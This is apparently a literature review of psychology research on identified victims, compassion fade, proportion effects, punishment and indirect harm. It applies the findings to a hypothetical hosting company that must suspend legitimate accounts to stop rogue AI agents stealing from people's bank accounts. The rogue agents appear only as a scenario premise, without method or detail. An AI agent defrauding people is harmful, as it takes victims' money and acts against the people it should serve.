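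The real-money experiments are therefore the best remaining evidence for the singularity effect, since the replication did not repeat them. In all three, with 78, 153 and 185 students, participants favored the single identified child. But the experiments came from the same two researchers at the same university and used photographs from the same group portrait. If the effect depends on those conditions, it is little help in predicting how people elsewhere will react to a customer without access to a server.

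### Does compassion fade as numbers rise?

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Compassion Fade* that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life. They found that the value people placed on lives went with their feelings, measured through self-reports and bodily responses. Describing several lives as a unit reversed the decline.

One explanation is that groups never stir much emotion. Another is that people expect a crowd's needs to be overwhelming and suppress their feelings in advance. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) tried to distinguish between the two. First, 61 students rated how costly it would be to help one child or eight from Darfur, in Sudan. Helping eight seemed costlier, at 4.5 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale, which gives people a motive to avoid caring about them.

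Cameron and Payne then asked 120 students how they felt about one or eight such children. Half of the students expected to be asked about donating later, and only that half felt less for eight children than for one. In a second experiment, the decline appeared only among people skilled at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared among participants told to dampen their feelings but not among those told to let the feelings come. Second-by-second ratings suggested that people held their emotions down from the start, rather than feeling strongly about the group and then recoiling.

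Someone who reads about 300 customers locked out by a suspension usually isn't asked for money and has no reason to suppress any feeling. On Cameron and Payne's evidence, that reader should feel as much for the 300 as for one of them. The provider's manager, however, has a motive to avoid sympathy for the crowd, because restoring 300 accounts costs far more than restoring one.

The broadest support for compassion fade comes from *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people in total. When there were more victims, people said they would help less and did help less. They also expected to feel less good about helping and to make less difference, but the number of victims had no significant effect on their empathetic concern. This suggests that donors care no less about people in a larger group but give less because the gift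 seems futile.

With 13,259 people in the pool, an average effect can be statistically significant and still tiny. In a single study of that size, a correlation of about .02 would have been significant. The samples averaged only 140 people, so publication bias could also have inflated the average effect, as it did in the literature on identification. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than any particular estimate of its size.

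The best-controlled large experiments outside the replication found no decline. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two, with 924 and 1,085 Americans. In the first, an appeal for poor mothers described one woman named Ruth, five named women, millions of women, or both Ruth and the millions. Participants could pledge part of a $50 prize they might win. The number of women made no difference to participants' feelings, pledges, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid.

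The second experiment addressed a flaw in the Rokia study, where the appeals differed in more than the number of victims. The statistical letter, for instance, used bullet points instead of a story and described adults as well as children. The new appeals were identical except that one named Rokia and the other referred to "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each came with a child's photograph, a map or no image. Again, neither the number nor the image had any effect.

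These experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of .11, about twice the average that Lee and Feeley found for identification, so they could have missed a small one. Their measure of policy support is the most useful part for this report, because earlier work had found that single cases produced less support for policies. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing information about poverty in general than after seeing one poor person's story. Another study found more support for climate policy when a news story concerned many polar bears than when it concerned one. The two experiments with Ruth and Rokia detected no difference in either direction.

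Location mattered much more. Americans supported aid for poor mothers in the United States far more strongly than aid for mothers in Kenya, and location accounted for about 16% of the variation in policy support. They also reported stronger feelings for the American mothers, though they did not pledge them significantly more money. So readers' support for a suspension may depend more on whether the bystanders are from their own country than on how many there are.

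### When the bystanders are a crowd

When a suspension catches thousands of legitimate accounts, each affected customer can be identified. Kogut and Ritov's results imply that naming them all would not help them and might even reduce sympathy for them. In their vaccine experiments, however, Wiss and colleagues found that naming a group of five increased help more reliably than naming a single child. When naming the single child reduced help, subjects' reactance, a feeling of resistance to pressure, accounted for the drop. A campaign that put one customer's face on every complaint could provoke the same resistance.

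A group may attract more support if people see it as a single unit. *More for the many* reports that people gave more to children who formed a family than to children with no stated connection. By the same reasoning, 300 unrelated customers would attract less support than 300 members of a farmers' cooperative or 300 users of a single school's website. Wording alone does not seem to be enough. *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging* (Garinther, 2021) tested whether describing refugees as people in a group, instead of as a group of people, would increase donations. It did not, and donations to the group did not differ from donations to one refugee.

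Otherwise, the bystanders are most likely to attract special sympathy if one of them stands out, as when a reporter picks one customer. Readers then evaluate that customer's loss separately, because they see one shop owner and no figures for the people spared. The single victim did best in Jerusalem under separate evaluation, although the replication suggests that any advantage is small.

The manager who decides on the suspension evaluates jointly, because the incident report sets the 300 against the 500. The experiments suggest that such comparisons shift people towards the larger number. But Kogut and Ritov's students compared one child with seven, a much easier choice than 300 against 500, and about a third of those who gave still picked the one child. More than half of the donors who could divide their money gave equal sums to both sides. A manager might make a similar compromise by suspending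 half the accounts and checking the rest, which would leave the agents with accounts to run on.

The company can also put its readers in the manager's position by publishing both numbers with the announcement, before the first customer's story appears. But Kogut and Ritov's students could see the faces of all seven children in the larger group, while the company can only estimate that about 500 people will be spared.

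## Large numbers and one photograph: psychic numbing and vividness

People give more weight to a harm that affects a large share of a group. This proportion effect also disadvantages the people whom a suspension protects, and it could shift opinion towards a host's customers even if naming those customers had no effect.

### Two refugee camps

In the summer of 1994, over a million Rwandans fled to Zaire, where cholera spread through the camps. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996, published in a journal in 1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 undergraduates to imagine being officials of a small developing country. The students judged four programs that cost about the same. One created jobs, another repaired roads, and the other two supplied clean water to refugees. Each water program would save 4,500 people, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp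 of 250,000.

Each student compared each water program with the jobs program and with the road program, on a scale from 6 in favor of one to 6 in favor of the other. The two water programs never appeared on the same page. On average, students preferred the small-camp program to the domestic programs by 0.45 points, and the domestic programs to the large-camp program by 0.20. This gap is significant but modest for a 13-point scale. Most students knew that both water programs would save the same number of people. Even so, when asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger one and 42% had no preference.

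Few students mentioned the risks that could make it sensible to prefer the small camp. Only one mentioned that handing out scarce water in a crowd of 250,000 might start a riot. Seven mentioned that the people saved might catch cholera again, and several of them saw this as a reason to help the larger camp.

In a second experiment, 162 students at the University of Oregon judged one camp at a time. A water-purification plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whatever the camp's size. Students rated the benefit of sending it at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had excluded the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

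In half the scenarios, the plane had a 60% chance of working, which cut the expected number of lives saved by two-fifths but lowered the average rating by only a third of a point. The size of the camp changed the rating by nearly two points, though it didn't affect how many people the plane would save.

In a third experiment, 165 students played the head of a medical charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% demanded more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100 lives.

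The same students then ranked three treatments with all the figures in front of them. The treatments would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, and 20,000 of 290,000. This time more than 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved, and about 16% by the share of patients saved. As with Kogut and Ritov's choice between one child and seven, seeing the options side by side moved people towards the larger number.

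### Why the curve flattens

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called the pattern psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation relates to the strength of its cause. They wanted to distinguish it from psychic numbing, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for the loss of feeling among Hiroshima survivors. Later writers, including Slovic, often use "psychic numbing" for both.

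Many sensations follow a power curve, *S* = *kM*^β, where *M* is the size of the stimulus, *S* is how large it feels, *k* is a constant and β is usually less than one. If β is 0.5 for brightness, a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright. In one experiment on judgments of war death tolls, β was 0.32. 9^0.32 is about 2, so a war with nine times the deaths would feel only about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, which fits a β of 0.5.) When the researchers expressed the same tolls as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing disappeared.

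Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare an intervention that cuts deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 with one that cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000. If β is 0.5 and *k* is 1, the felt loss is the square root of the number of deaths. It falls by 13.1 in the smaller tragedy, from 44.7 to 31.6, but by only 1.6 in the larger one, from 314.6 to 313.0. Saving 1,000 lives therefore feels about eight times as valuable in the smaller tragedy. The value curve in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under risk, flattens in a similar way.

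A flattening curve and a preference for large percentages often predict the same choice, but they are different explanations. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2023; first published in 2007) describes an experiment that separates them. Some college students judged an airport-safety measure expected to save 150 lives, and others judged one expected to save 98% of 150 lives. Support was higher for the 98%, and even for 85%, although these versions saved fewer people, which the curve cannot explain. Slovic argues that 98% is obviously close to the best possible result, while saving 150 lives is good but hard to evaluate without a comparison.

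An article published by the British Academy attributes the flattening of people's response to large death tolls to experience instead. Most fatal events kill few people and only a few kill many. If people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember, an increase from five deaths to 50 will feel larger than one from 5,000 to 50,000, because they remember many events in the first range and hardly any in the second. This predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in Britain than in a country used to mass deaths. By the same logic, readers who often hear of outages affecting millions of accounts would find the loss of 2,000 accounts unremarkable.

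### Slovic's argument about mass killing

Slovic wanted to explain why people who go to great lengths for one person in distress do so little about genocide. He argues that feelings move people to help, that images and attention produce those feelings, and that statistics don't evoke images or attract attention. Feeling grows more slowly as the death toll rises, so the next thousand deaths in a massacre add almost nothing to what people already feel.

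Slovic saw that the curve could not explain everything. If feeling rises steeply with the first deaths and then levels off, it stays high, so the first killings should cause lasting alarm. He therefore suggested that feeling might peak at a single victim and then decline, a pattern called compassion fade. Because feelings are unreliable in either case, he concluded that governments need laws and institutions that compel them to act when evidence of genocide appears. In *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024), he still holds that people value a life less when it is one of many endangered by a larger tragedy.

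News coverage could be a simpler explanation for Slovic's own examples. He reports that in all of 2004, the nightly news on the three main American networks gave the killings in Darfur 18 minutes, five minutes and three minutes. Viewers who saw so little of Darfur had little chance to become numb to it. After the Asian tsunami that December, which had an enormous death toll and intense coverage, private donors gave more than $1 billion. Slovic credits the coverage, which implies that people can respond strongly to a large death toll if they see the victims. He also wrote that his account needed further testing and that politics creates its own obstacles.

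His proposed remedy applies more directly to a hosting company than his diagnosis does. A company could decide before any incident how many legitimate accounts it would suspend for a given reduction in harm, when it doesn't yet know which customers would be affected and no one has complained.

One of Slovic's anecdotes resembles a suspension more than any of the charity experiments do. In 2001, the British government was slaughtering millions of cattle to stop foot-and-mouth disease. This preventive measure killed individual animals to protect others that nobody could identify. Slovic writes that the killing continued until a newspaper printed a photograph of Phoenix, a 12-day-old calf due for slaughter, which led the government to change its policy. He cites no source for this, and by his own account the epidemic was already waning and campaigners were demanding an end to the cull, so the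 photograph may only have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

### Numbing in one design, the reverse in the other

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They ran the comparison with domestic programs three times and the plane experiment twice. The table gives ηp² for the effect of camp size, with its 90% confidence interval.

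| Experiment | ηp² (90% interval) | Camp that people favored |
|---|---|---|
| Water against domestic programs, original | .14 (.02 to .28) | Smaller |
| Replication 1a | .06 (.02 to .10) | Larger |
| Replication 1b | .21 (.17 to .26) | Larger |
| Replication 1c | .13 (.08 to .17) | Larger |
| Sending the plane, original | .55 (.45 to .62) | Smaller |
| Replication 2a | .62 (.58 to .66) | Smaller |
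| Replication 2b | .24 (.21 to .27) | Smaller |

The plane experiment replicated both times, though one effect was less than half the size of the original. The comparison with domestic programs failed all three times, each time with a significant effect in the opposite direction. The "sensitization" in the title refers to this reversal, in which people valued the same 4,500 lives more when they were a smaller share of those at risk. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, the atlas entry for the original paper, lists no other replications and records the outcome as mixed.

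These ηp² values are not comparable with the .06 from the Rokia experiment. In the refugee experiments, each person judged both sizes of camp, so the calculation leaves out differences between people, which makes the effect look larger.

Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the reversal, including how people compared the options, their political ideology, their knowledge, and a wish to put their own country first. For example, people who weigh foreign aid against jobs and roads at home may see the larger camp as a more serious emergency, and so as a better reason to spend money abroad.

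Perhaps more importantly, the plane scenarios stated that the plane would raise the share of the camp's need that was met from 5% to 50%, or from 5% to 7%. The program descriptions gave the number of lives and the size of the camp, and left students to work out the percentage. The airport experiment also stated its percentages. If stating them is what produces the proportion effect, a report that a company cut off "40% of its customers" will arouse more opposition than one that gives only the number of customers.

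### Four possible causes and the one that held up

Jenni and Loewenstein tested vividness, certainty, timing and the share at risk separately, using pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in only one of these factors.

To test vividness, they described a road accident in which the person needing a helicopter was either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. To test certainty, they compared ten contaminated yogurts that would kill whoever had eaten them with yogurt that gave each of 1,000 buyers a 1% chance of dying. To test timing, they described a villager who either had already been exposed to a toxic dose of pesticide or was about to be. To test the share at risk, they described a program that would save 25 lives a year, either by preventing all 25 deaths at one highway interchange or by preventing 25 of the 50,000 deaths on American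 roads.

In the first study, 86 people rated the scenarios separately and 41 compared them side by side. The table shows how many people put more weight on the scenario the theory favored, then how many put more weight on the other. The rest rated them equal.

| Possible cause | Rated separately | Compared side by side | Second study (121 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description | 8 to 13 | 4 to 1 | No significant difference |
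| Certain deaths | 26 to 6 | 11 to 8 | No significant difference |
| Harm already done | 12 to 24 | 7 to 9 | No significant difference |
| Larger share at risk | 44 to 13 | 21 to 3 | Predicted order, p just under .06 |

Only the share at risk had an effect in every test. Certainty had a significant effect when people rated the scenarios separately, but not when they compared them or in the second study. Even that effect may reflect blame, since a company that sells contaminated yogurt seems more at fault than one whose customers have an unknown allergy. As for timing, people who rated the scenarios separately cared more about preventing the harm than about treating it afterwards.

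The interchange result has an obvious weakness, because a program that ends every death at one place sounds more effective and believable than one that trims a national total. Jenni and Loewenstein removed this problem in the second study. Visitors to Pittsburgh's airport all read about the same barriers and footbridge, which would prevent two pedestrian deaths a year at one crossing. The descriptions differed only in whether those deaths were two of four at the crossing, two of 112 in the region or two of 1,700 in the state. On a ten-point priority scale, the first description scored about 0.9 points above the last. With an average of fewer than 40 people per version, the result fell just short of the usual standard for significance.

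The two researchers concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely a matter of proportion, since an identified victim is a reference group of one, and all of that group will die without help. Small and Loewenstein later called this idea somewhat surprising, and the results of their numbers game were evidence against it. Students gave more to a counterpart they had already drawn, although the proportion of people in need was the same. The other 1997 papers reporting a proportion effect do not settle the matter, because they concern proportions and not identification.

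Jenni and Loewenstein did not think policy should follow the proportion effect, because almost any hazard can be assigned a reference group of any size. They point out that it probably makes no sense to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of everybody.

### Two thousand customers and two thousand fraud victims

Suppose a hosting company has 5,000 customers, and rogue agents are using many of its accounts to steal from people's bank accounts. To stop them quickly, the company must also lock out 2,000 legitimate customers. The suspension will spare 2,000 people from fraud in a country of 60 million. Assume that each locked-out customer loses as much as each fraud victim would have lost, and that the company's decision-makers don't know the names or faces of any of these 4,000 people.

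The two sides are equal in number, but the customers are 40% of their group, while the fraud victims are 0.0033% (one in 30,000) of theirs. The customers' share is 12,000 times as large.

Nobody's concern differs by a factor of 12,000. The interchange scenarios give a better idea of the tilt, because there too the number of victims was equal and only the group changed. About 51% of those who rated the scenarios separately thought the lives in the small group were more important, 15% chose the large group, and 34% rated them equal. If 100 newspaper readers divided the same way over the suspension, 51 would side with the customers, 15 would side with the fraud victims, and 34 would have no preference. The customers would lead by 36 points even without a photograph. This is only a rough guide, because the scenarios concerned deaths and the smaller program saved the whole group, not 40% of it.

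The value curve also favors the customers. Nobody had lost an account the day before, so their losses start at zero, where the curve is steepest. Preventing fraud reduces a total that is already large, where the curve is flatter. Suppose a million people a year fall victim to fraud in this country. With a β of 0.5, going from zero to 2,000 locked-out customers adds 44.7 units of felt loss, while going from 1,000,000 fraud victims to 998,000 removes 1.0. With a β of 0.9, which makes the curve much gentler, the customers' loss still feels about twice as large as the reduction in fraud. The two sides balance only when β is 1, so that every loss counts the same.

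The result depends on who chooses the comparison group. A customers' association will say that the company cut off 40% of its users. The company could reply that the same 2,000 people are 0.0033% of the country or, if it knew that the agents had a list of 2,100 targets, that the suspension saved 95% of the targets. The airport experiment suggests that the second reply would work better, because it presents the people spared as a high percentage of a group.

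A larger number on one side would also help. When students saw the number of lives each treatment saved listed together, most ranked the treatments by that number. If the suspension spared 4,000 people and readers saw both figures, the proportion effect would probably sway a minority of them.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

The best-known evidence that a picture can move people when numbers do not comes from the Syrian war. On September 2, 2015, photographs showed a small Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, lying face-down on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw them on social media, and the next day they were on front pages around the world. By then the war had killed about 250,000 people in more than four years, and monitors had published the rising toll throughout.

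Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan" jumped within days, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. Google publishes only relative figures, with the busiest day set to 100, so they show the shape of the rise but not how many people searched.

The donations are easier to interpret. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on August 4, four weeks before the photographs appeared. The fund took in an average of 34,284 kronor a day in the week before the photographs and 1,908,437 kronor a day in the week after, about 55 times as much. The daily average fell nearly 80% in the second week, to 404,626 kronor. By the sixth week it was 57,990 kronor, not significantly different from the average before the photographs. These figures exclude single gifts of more than a million kronor.

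The number of daily donations rose even more, to over 100 times its earlier level, and took five weeks to fall back. Since the number of gifts grew about twice as much as the money, the average gift must have roughly halved. The week of the photographs therefore brought in many new donors who gave smaller amounts. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory result, by contrast, a particular victim made existing givers more generous without adding to their number.

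Some of the response lasted, as new monthly donors increased from 106 in August to 1,061 in September and almost none had cancelled by January 2016. One-off gifts dried up even though between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees were still seeking asylum in Sweden each month. The Conversation commentary *How much power can one image actually have?* (2017) likewise observes that pictures of suffering usually produce a short emotional reaction and not a sustained humanitarian response.

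The jump within a week is too large to be ordinary variation, so something at the start of September made Swedes give. We can't tell from the series whether it was the picture. Refugees were in the news that week for other reasons, and on the night of September 4 Austria and Germany agreed to let in thousands of people stranded in Hungary. Newspapers that printed the photograph also printed the boy's story, his family's journey and often the details of a fund. The Red Cross series has no comparison group, such as a country whose papers did not run the picture or a charity for an unrelated cause, and it began only four weeks before the jump.

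Researchers studied this photograph because the world had reacted to it. Newspapers published other moving pictures of refugee children in the following year, and little changed. The Kurdi series therefore shows roughly the most that a photograph and its surrounding coverage can do, and is weak evidence of what the next one will do.

The comparison with the death toll is also less striking than it seems, because monitors released the toll in regular updates, each slightly higher than the last, and small increases are rarely news. A sudden report that 250,000 people had died in a day would have filled front pages without any photograph.

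### Pictures and stories under controlled conditions

Experiments that isolate the effect of a picture mostly find that it is small. Jenni and Loewenstein's second study included the scenario closest to a shutdown decision. An earthquake has trapped a man or woman in a collapsed parking garage, and traffic on the highway alongside might shake the rubble. Closing the highway would slightly reduce the danger, but it would force 230,000 cars a day onto other streets and add an hour and a half to the average trip into the city.

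Some people read only about "a man" or "a woman". Others read a news story that gave the victim's age, job and family, and some also saw a photograph. One victim was a teacher whose wife was praying for him. The researchers invented eight victims to avoid relying on an especially likable one, and drew their ages and jobs at random to match the American population.

Support for closing the road was highest when there was no description, but it did not differ significantly between the three versions. People who saw a photograph said they cared least about the victim, although that difference was not significant either. Jenni and Loewenstein had expected the opposite, as had most of the colleagues they asked, and they accepted that an exceptionally sympathetic victim might still have an effect. With 35 to 41 people per group, the study could also have missed a small effect.

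Later work mostly agrees, although a photograph did raise gifts in Kogut and Ritov's first study.

These results and the Swedish donations are compatible if pictures mainly affect how many people hear about a victim, rather than how each person responds. In an experiment, everyone reads the material the researcher gives them, so a picture can only change what they think of it. One morning in September 2015, a picture determined whether millions of people thought about Syrian refugees at all. The many small gifts to the Red Cross fit this explanation. Nobody has tested it with a suspension, but it predicts that a photograph of a locked-out shopkeeper would change few minds among people already reading about the case, but would bring it to thousands who had never heard of it.

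If a story does spread, the Swedish figures suggest that the pressure will be heaviest in the first week, when a provider that has suspended accounts is deciding whether to reverse course, and much lighter in the second. A decision made then can outlast the attention that prompted it, as the monthly donors' payments did. A company that promises under pressure never again to suspend accounts in bulk will still be bound by that promise when the next group of agents arrives.

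## Experiments in which a named person is harmed by an action or blamed for one

Donors in the experiments on Rokia and the sick children could only give help or withhold it. A company that suspends accounts takes something away from some people to protect others, and it usually accuses someone of abuse. Experiments on punishment, harm done for a good end, and public health restrictions come closer to the company's choice.

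### Anger at an identified cheat

In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) tested whether identification also affects anger. Each player could put money into a pot that benefited the whole group, or keep it and still profit from what the others put in. In a second round, those who had contributed could spend some of their own money to punish players who had not. Some contributors faced an identified non-contributor and others an unidentified one, although identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. Contributors punished identified non-contributors more harshly than unidentified ones. They also reported more anger, which statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in punishment.

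Small and Loewenstein proposed that identifying a person strengthens whatever people already feel about them, so it should increase both sympathy for a victim and anger at a wrongdoer. If a hosting company suspended rogue AI agents, a newspaper story about a shop owner locked out by the suspension would then reduce support for it, while a story about the person who launched the agents would restore some of that support.

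Later experiments mostly contradict the prediction about anger. Blanke and Twardawski review them in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. In 2009, Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov also expected people to punish identified offenders more, but found that people wanted to punish them less. *Law and Identifiability* (Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut, 2017) reports the same leniency for minor offenses such as littering in a park or breaking a contract. In a 2019 study by Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, participants read about an accusation of sexual harassment. When the accused was identified, participants judged that person more favorably and supported disciplinary action or criminal charges less.

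Blanke and Twardawski think the conflict comes from who is doing the punishing. Small and Loewenstein's players had lost money to the people they punished, and victims attend mostly to the harm. Outsiders attend more to why the offender did it, and knowing something about the offender makes it easier to imagine a reason. A 2011 study by Kogut fits this account. People who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while people who took the offender's perspective wanted to punish the identified one less. People given no instruction about perspective were also more lenient toward the identified offender.

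None of these studies directly compared victims with uninvolved outsiders, so Blanke and Twardawski planned an online experiment about a pickpocketing. Participants would read about the theft either as the person robbed or as someone who had only heard about it, and the thief would be either identified or not. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect data, accepted the plan in September 2024 (Conry-Murray, 2024, *Punishing Offenders*).

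Their explanation is plausible, but they devised it to fit existing results, and the studies differ in other ways. Small and Loewenstein's players spent real money, whereas Kogut's subjects only stated an intention. The offense may also matter. Conry-Murray suggests that littering may seem understandable once you see the litterer as a person. People may not extend that understanding to someone whose agents emptied bank accounts.

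### Who counts as the culprit?

Readers could blame several people for a lockout, including the manager who ordered it, the person who launched the agents and a customer whose weak password let an agent in. Under Blanke and Twardawski's hypothesis, learning the manager's name should make the locked-out customers angrier, because they are the victims. But newspaper readers, who have lost nothing, should judge a named manager more gently than an anonymous "security team". A company that sends an executive to apologize in person might therefore win over the public and still anger its own customers.

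The harassment study resembles the case of a customer the company has wrongly accused more than any donation experiment does, because its participants also had to decide whether to support measures against a person who might be innocent. Its result suggests that naming a flagged customer would reduce support for the suspension even before anyone knew whether the accusation was true. People the agents had robbed might instead blame the named account holder.

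Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues point out that legislators write rules for people they cannot identify, while judges usually decide the cases of people they can, so the two may reach different results on similar facts. A hosting company both writes rules and decides individual cases. Its policy team may set a 30-day suspension for any customer who breaks the security terms. Its appeals staff then read a message from a named baker who committed a minor breach of contract by reusing an old password. If they are as lenient as the subjects in the experiments, they will restore more accounts than the policy team intended, and some of those accounts may still have a rogue agent in them.

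Identification could also increase the blame that falls on the bystander. Some people hold just-world beliefs, meaning they think people generally get what they deserve, and may explain a stranger's misfortune that way. *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative* reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, with 363 people, identifying the victim strengthened the link between just-world beliefs and victim blaming when no offender was prominent in the story, and weakened it when one was. Naming a locked-out customer might therefore lead people with these beliefs to blame the customer more, since a story about a rogue agent may have no human offender. But the second experiment, with 1,143 people and a somewhat different design, reproduced neither result, so it gives no reason to expect this extra blame.

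### Identified members of a rival group

The results of *Ally or adversary* (Ritov and Kogut, 2011) are harder to explain with the idea that identification strengthens existing feelings. In its three experiments, people decided how much to give to members of their own group or of a group in conflict with it. The experiments used hypothetical gifts and a dictator game, in which one player divides real money with another who has no say.

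Ritov and Kogut later summarized the result in *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups*: identifying the recipient increased generosity toward a member of the rival group and decreased it toward a member of one's own. If identification simply amplified feelings, people should have given less to an identified rival than to an unidentified one. The result also differs from the pattern between nations that are not in conflict, where identification mostly helps people's own compatriots.

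One possible explanation is that people see an anonymous rival as representing the whole hostile group and an anonymous ally as representing everyone on their own side. Identifying the rival or ally would lead people to see an individual instead, which would reduce their hostility toward the rival and their loyalty to the ally.

This matters if the public already dislikes a particular host's customers, for instance because the host is known for tolerating spammers. Readers might be glad to hear that 300 of its customers had lost service, but less so after learning that one of them ran a hospice website. Among the host's other customers, who may see the 300 as people like themselves, naming one of them could have no effect or even reduce support. But most readers are not in conflict with any host's customers, so the cross-national pattern is probably a better guide for them.

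### Harm as a by-product

A company that locks out 300 legitimate customers gains nothing from harming them and would avoid it if it could. People tend to judge this kind of harm less severely. In a 2002 study, Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found that people think an action is more wrong when it harms someone directly than when it causes the same harm indirectly.

Researchers asked 54 people online to compare pairs of actions in eight scenarios. In one, a parasite threatens 200 species that survive only in a zoo. The zookeeper can save most of them by painlessly poisoning the five species in which the parasite breeds, or by poisoning the parasite itself, which would also wipe out five other species of equal value. In another, an official wants to break the rules to stop Mr. Y, a former alcoholic, from getting the next available liver. He can lower Mr. Y's priority score by 20 points or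 raise everybody else's by 20. On average, people thought the direct actions, such as poisoning the animals or lowering Mr. Y's score, were worse than the indirect ones (d = 0.70).

*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the zoo and liver scenarios with Hong Kong students and American online workers. The table gives the percentage who judged the direct action worse minus the percentage who judged the indirect action worse.

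| Sample | Scenario | Lead, in percentage points | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (46 people) | Liver | 33 | 0.55 |
| | Zoo | 33 | 0.41 |
| United States (314 people) | Liver | 15 | 0.24 |
| | Zoo | 26 | 0.36 |

All four results were significant and in the predicted direction. The Hong Kong students were taking a course on biases in judgment, which should have made the effect harder to find.

Ziano and colleagues combined these results with the original study and got a d of 0.47 for the liver and 0.46 for the zoo. Those figures are somewhat high because they include the original estimate that the replication was meant to check. The two new samples alone, weighted by size, give about 0.28 for the liver and 0.37 for the zoo.

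The drop from 0.70 may exaggerate how much the effect shrank, because the original figure covers all eight scenarios and each new figure covers only one. Averaging a person's answers cancels out some of their randomness, which lowers the standard deviation and raises d. If answers to different scenarios correlate at 0.3, for example, a d of 0.44 for a single scenario becomes about 0.70 for the average of eight.

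Many people did not think the direct action was worse. The averages and standard deviations imply that in the American liver scenario, about 30% thought the direct action was worse, 15% thought the indirect action was worse and 55% saw no difference. In the zoo scenario, the figures were about 43%, 17% and 40%.

Among Americans who said the directness of the harm affected their judgment, ratings of directness and wrongness correlated at .56 in the liver case and .61 in the zoo case. Ratings of intent, appearances, and whether the harm came from doing something or from letting it happen also correlated with wrongness, but usually less strongly. Ziano and colleagues note that these correlations cannot show what caused the judgments.

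### Which lockouts are by-products?

The zoo scenario is fairly similar to the choices a provider faces. Closing a hijacked account is like poisoning the animals in which the parasite breeds, because the company acts on the bystander's property to reach the agent inside it. Seizing a server that agents share with 300 ordinary websites is more like poisoning the parasites. On this evidence, people would judge the seizure less harshly than 300 separate suspensions, even if the customers lost the same files for the same week.

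Customers flagged by mistake fit neither option neatly. The company cuts off their accounts directly, but only because it wrongly believes that an agent is running them. The zookeeper in the scenario makes no mistake and knows exactly which species he will lose, so the experiment is little help with customers who ask why nobody checked.

If the company spends a week checking accounts, the agents harm the 500 because the company failed to stop them. People judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions with the same result, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. This gives managers a reason to delay whether or not the victims are identified. However, Royzman and Baron found in a third experiment, with 69 people, that omission bias was weaker when the harm was indirect. So a manager who can stop the agents by taking down a shared server should feel less pressure to wait than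 one who must suspend customers individually.

These experiments are a limited guide to public reactions for two reasons. Participants saw both options side by side, while newspaper readers usually learn only what the company did. Ziano and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Neeru Paharia and colleagues in which the preference for indirect harm depended on whether people judged the options together or separately. The experiments also never varied whether the victim was identified. Mr. Y is a particular patient with a history, and the effect among American participants was slightly weaker for him than for the nameless species, but that difference was borderline and the scenarios differ in many other respects. These results don't show whether a photograph of one shop owner would make a by-product feel like a deliberate injury.

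### Naming someone whom a restriction might have saved

Like suspending an AI agent, COVID-19 restrictions required everyone to give something up at once to protect people whom nobody could identify in advance. Researchers tested whether a story about a sick person made the public more willing to accept the restrictions.

Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, first asked 1,596 people to rate how persuasive 56 short messages were. One of the best-rated was about Fiona, a previously healthy 26-year-old who was on a ventilator and fighting for her life. It ended with a warning that this could happen to any reader and a request to stay home.

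In May 2020, Pink and colleagues studied 1,627 Americans who were not fully following the guidelines. They showed each person Fiona's story, one of three other persuasive messages, a standard health message or nothing, then measured how much people intended to improve on six behaviors, including staying at home and wearing a mask. Compared with no message, Fiona's story raised the score by 0.165 and the standard message by 0.106. The main analysis compared these two messages directly among people who had spent at least two seconds reading. Fiona's story scored 0.080 higher, but the difference was not significant, and the margin of error included both no advantage and an advantage larger than the standard message's whole effect.

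Pink and colleagues ran two more experiments, bringing the total to 3,719 people across all three. None of the persuasive messages, including Fiona's story, consistently beat the standard one. Her story also did not test sympathy alone, because "this could be any of us" appeals to fear for oneself.

*Your health vs. my liberty* (Byrd and Białek, 2021) describes two experiments with a total of 998 people. Everyone saw a common public health message with an image of either individual or statistical victims. Showing individual victims increased intentions to comply in only one experiment, and people's philosophical beliefs predicted compliance better than the type of victim did.

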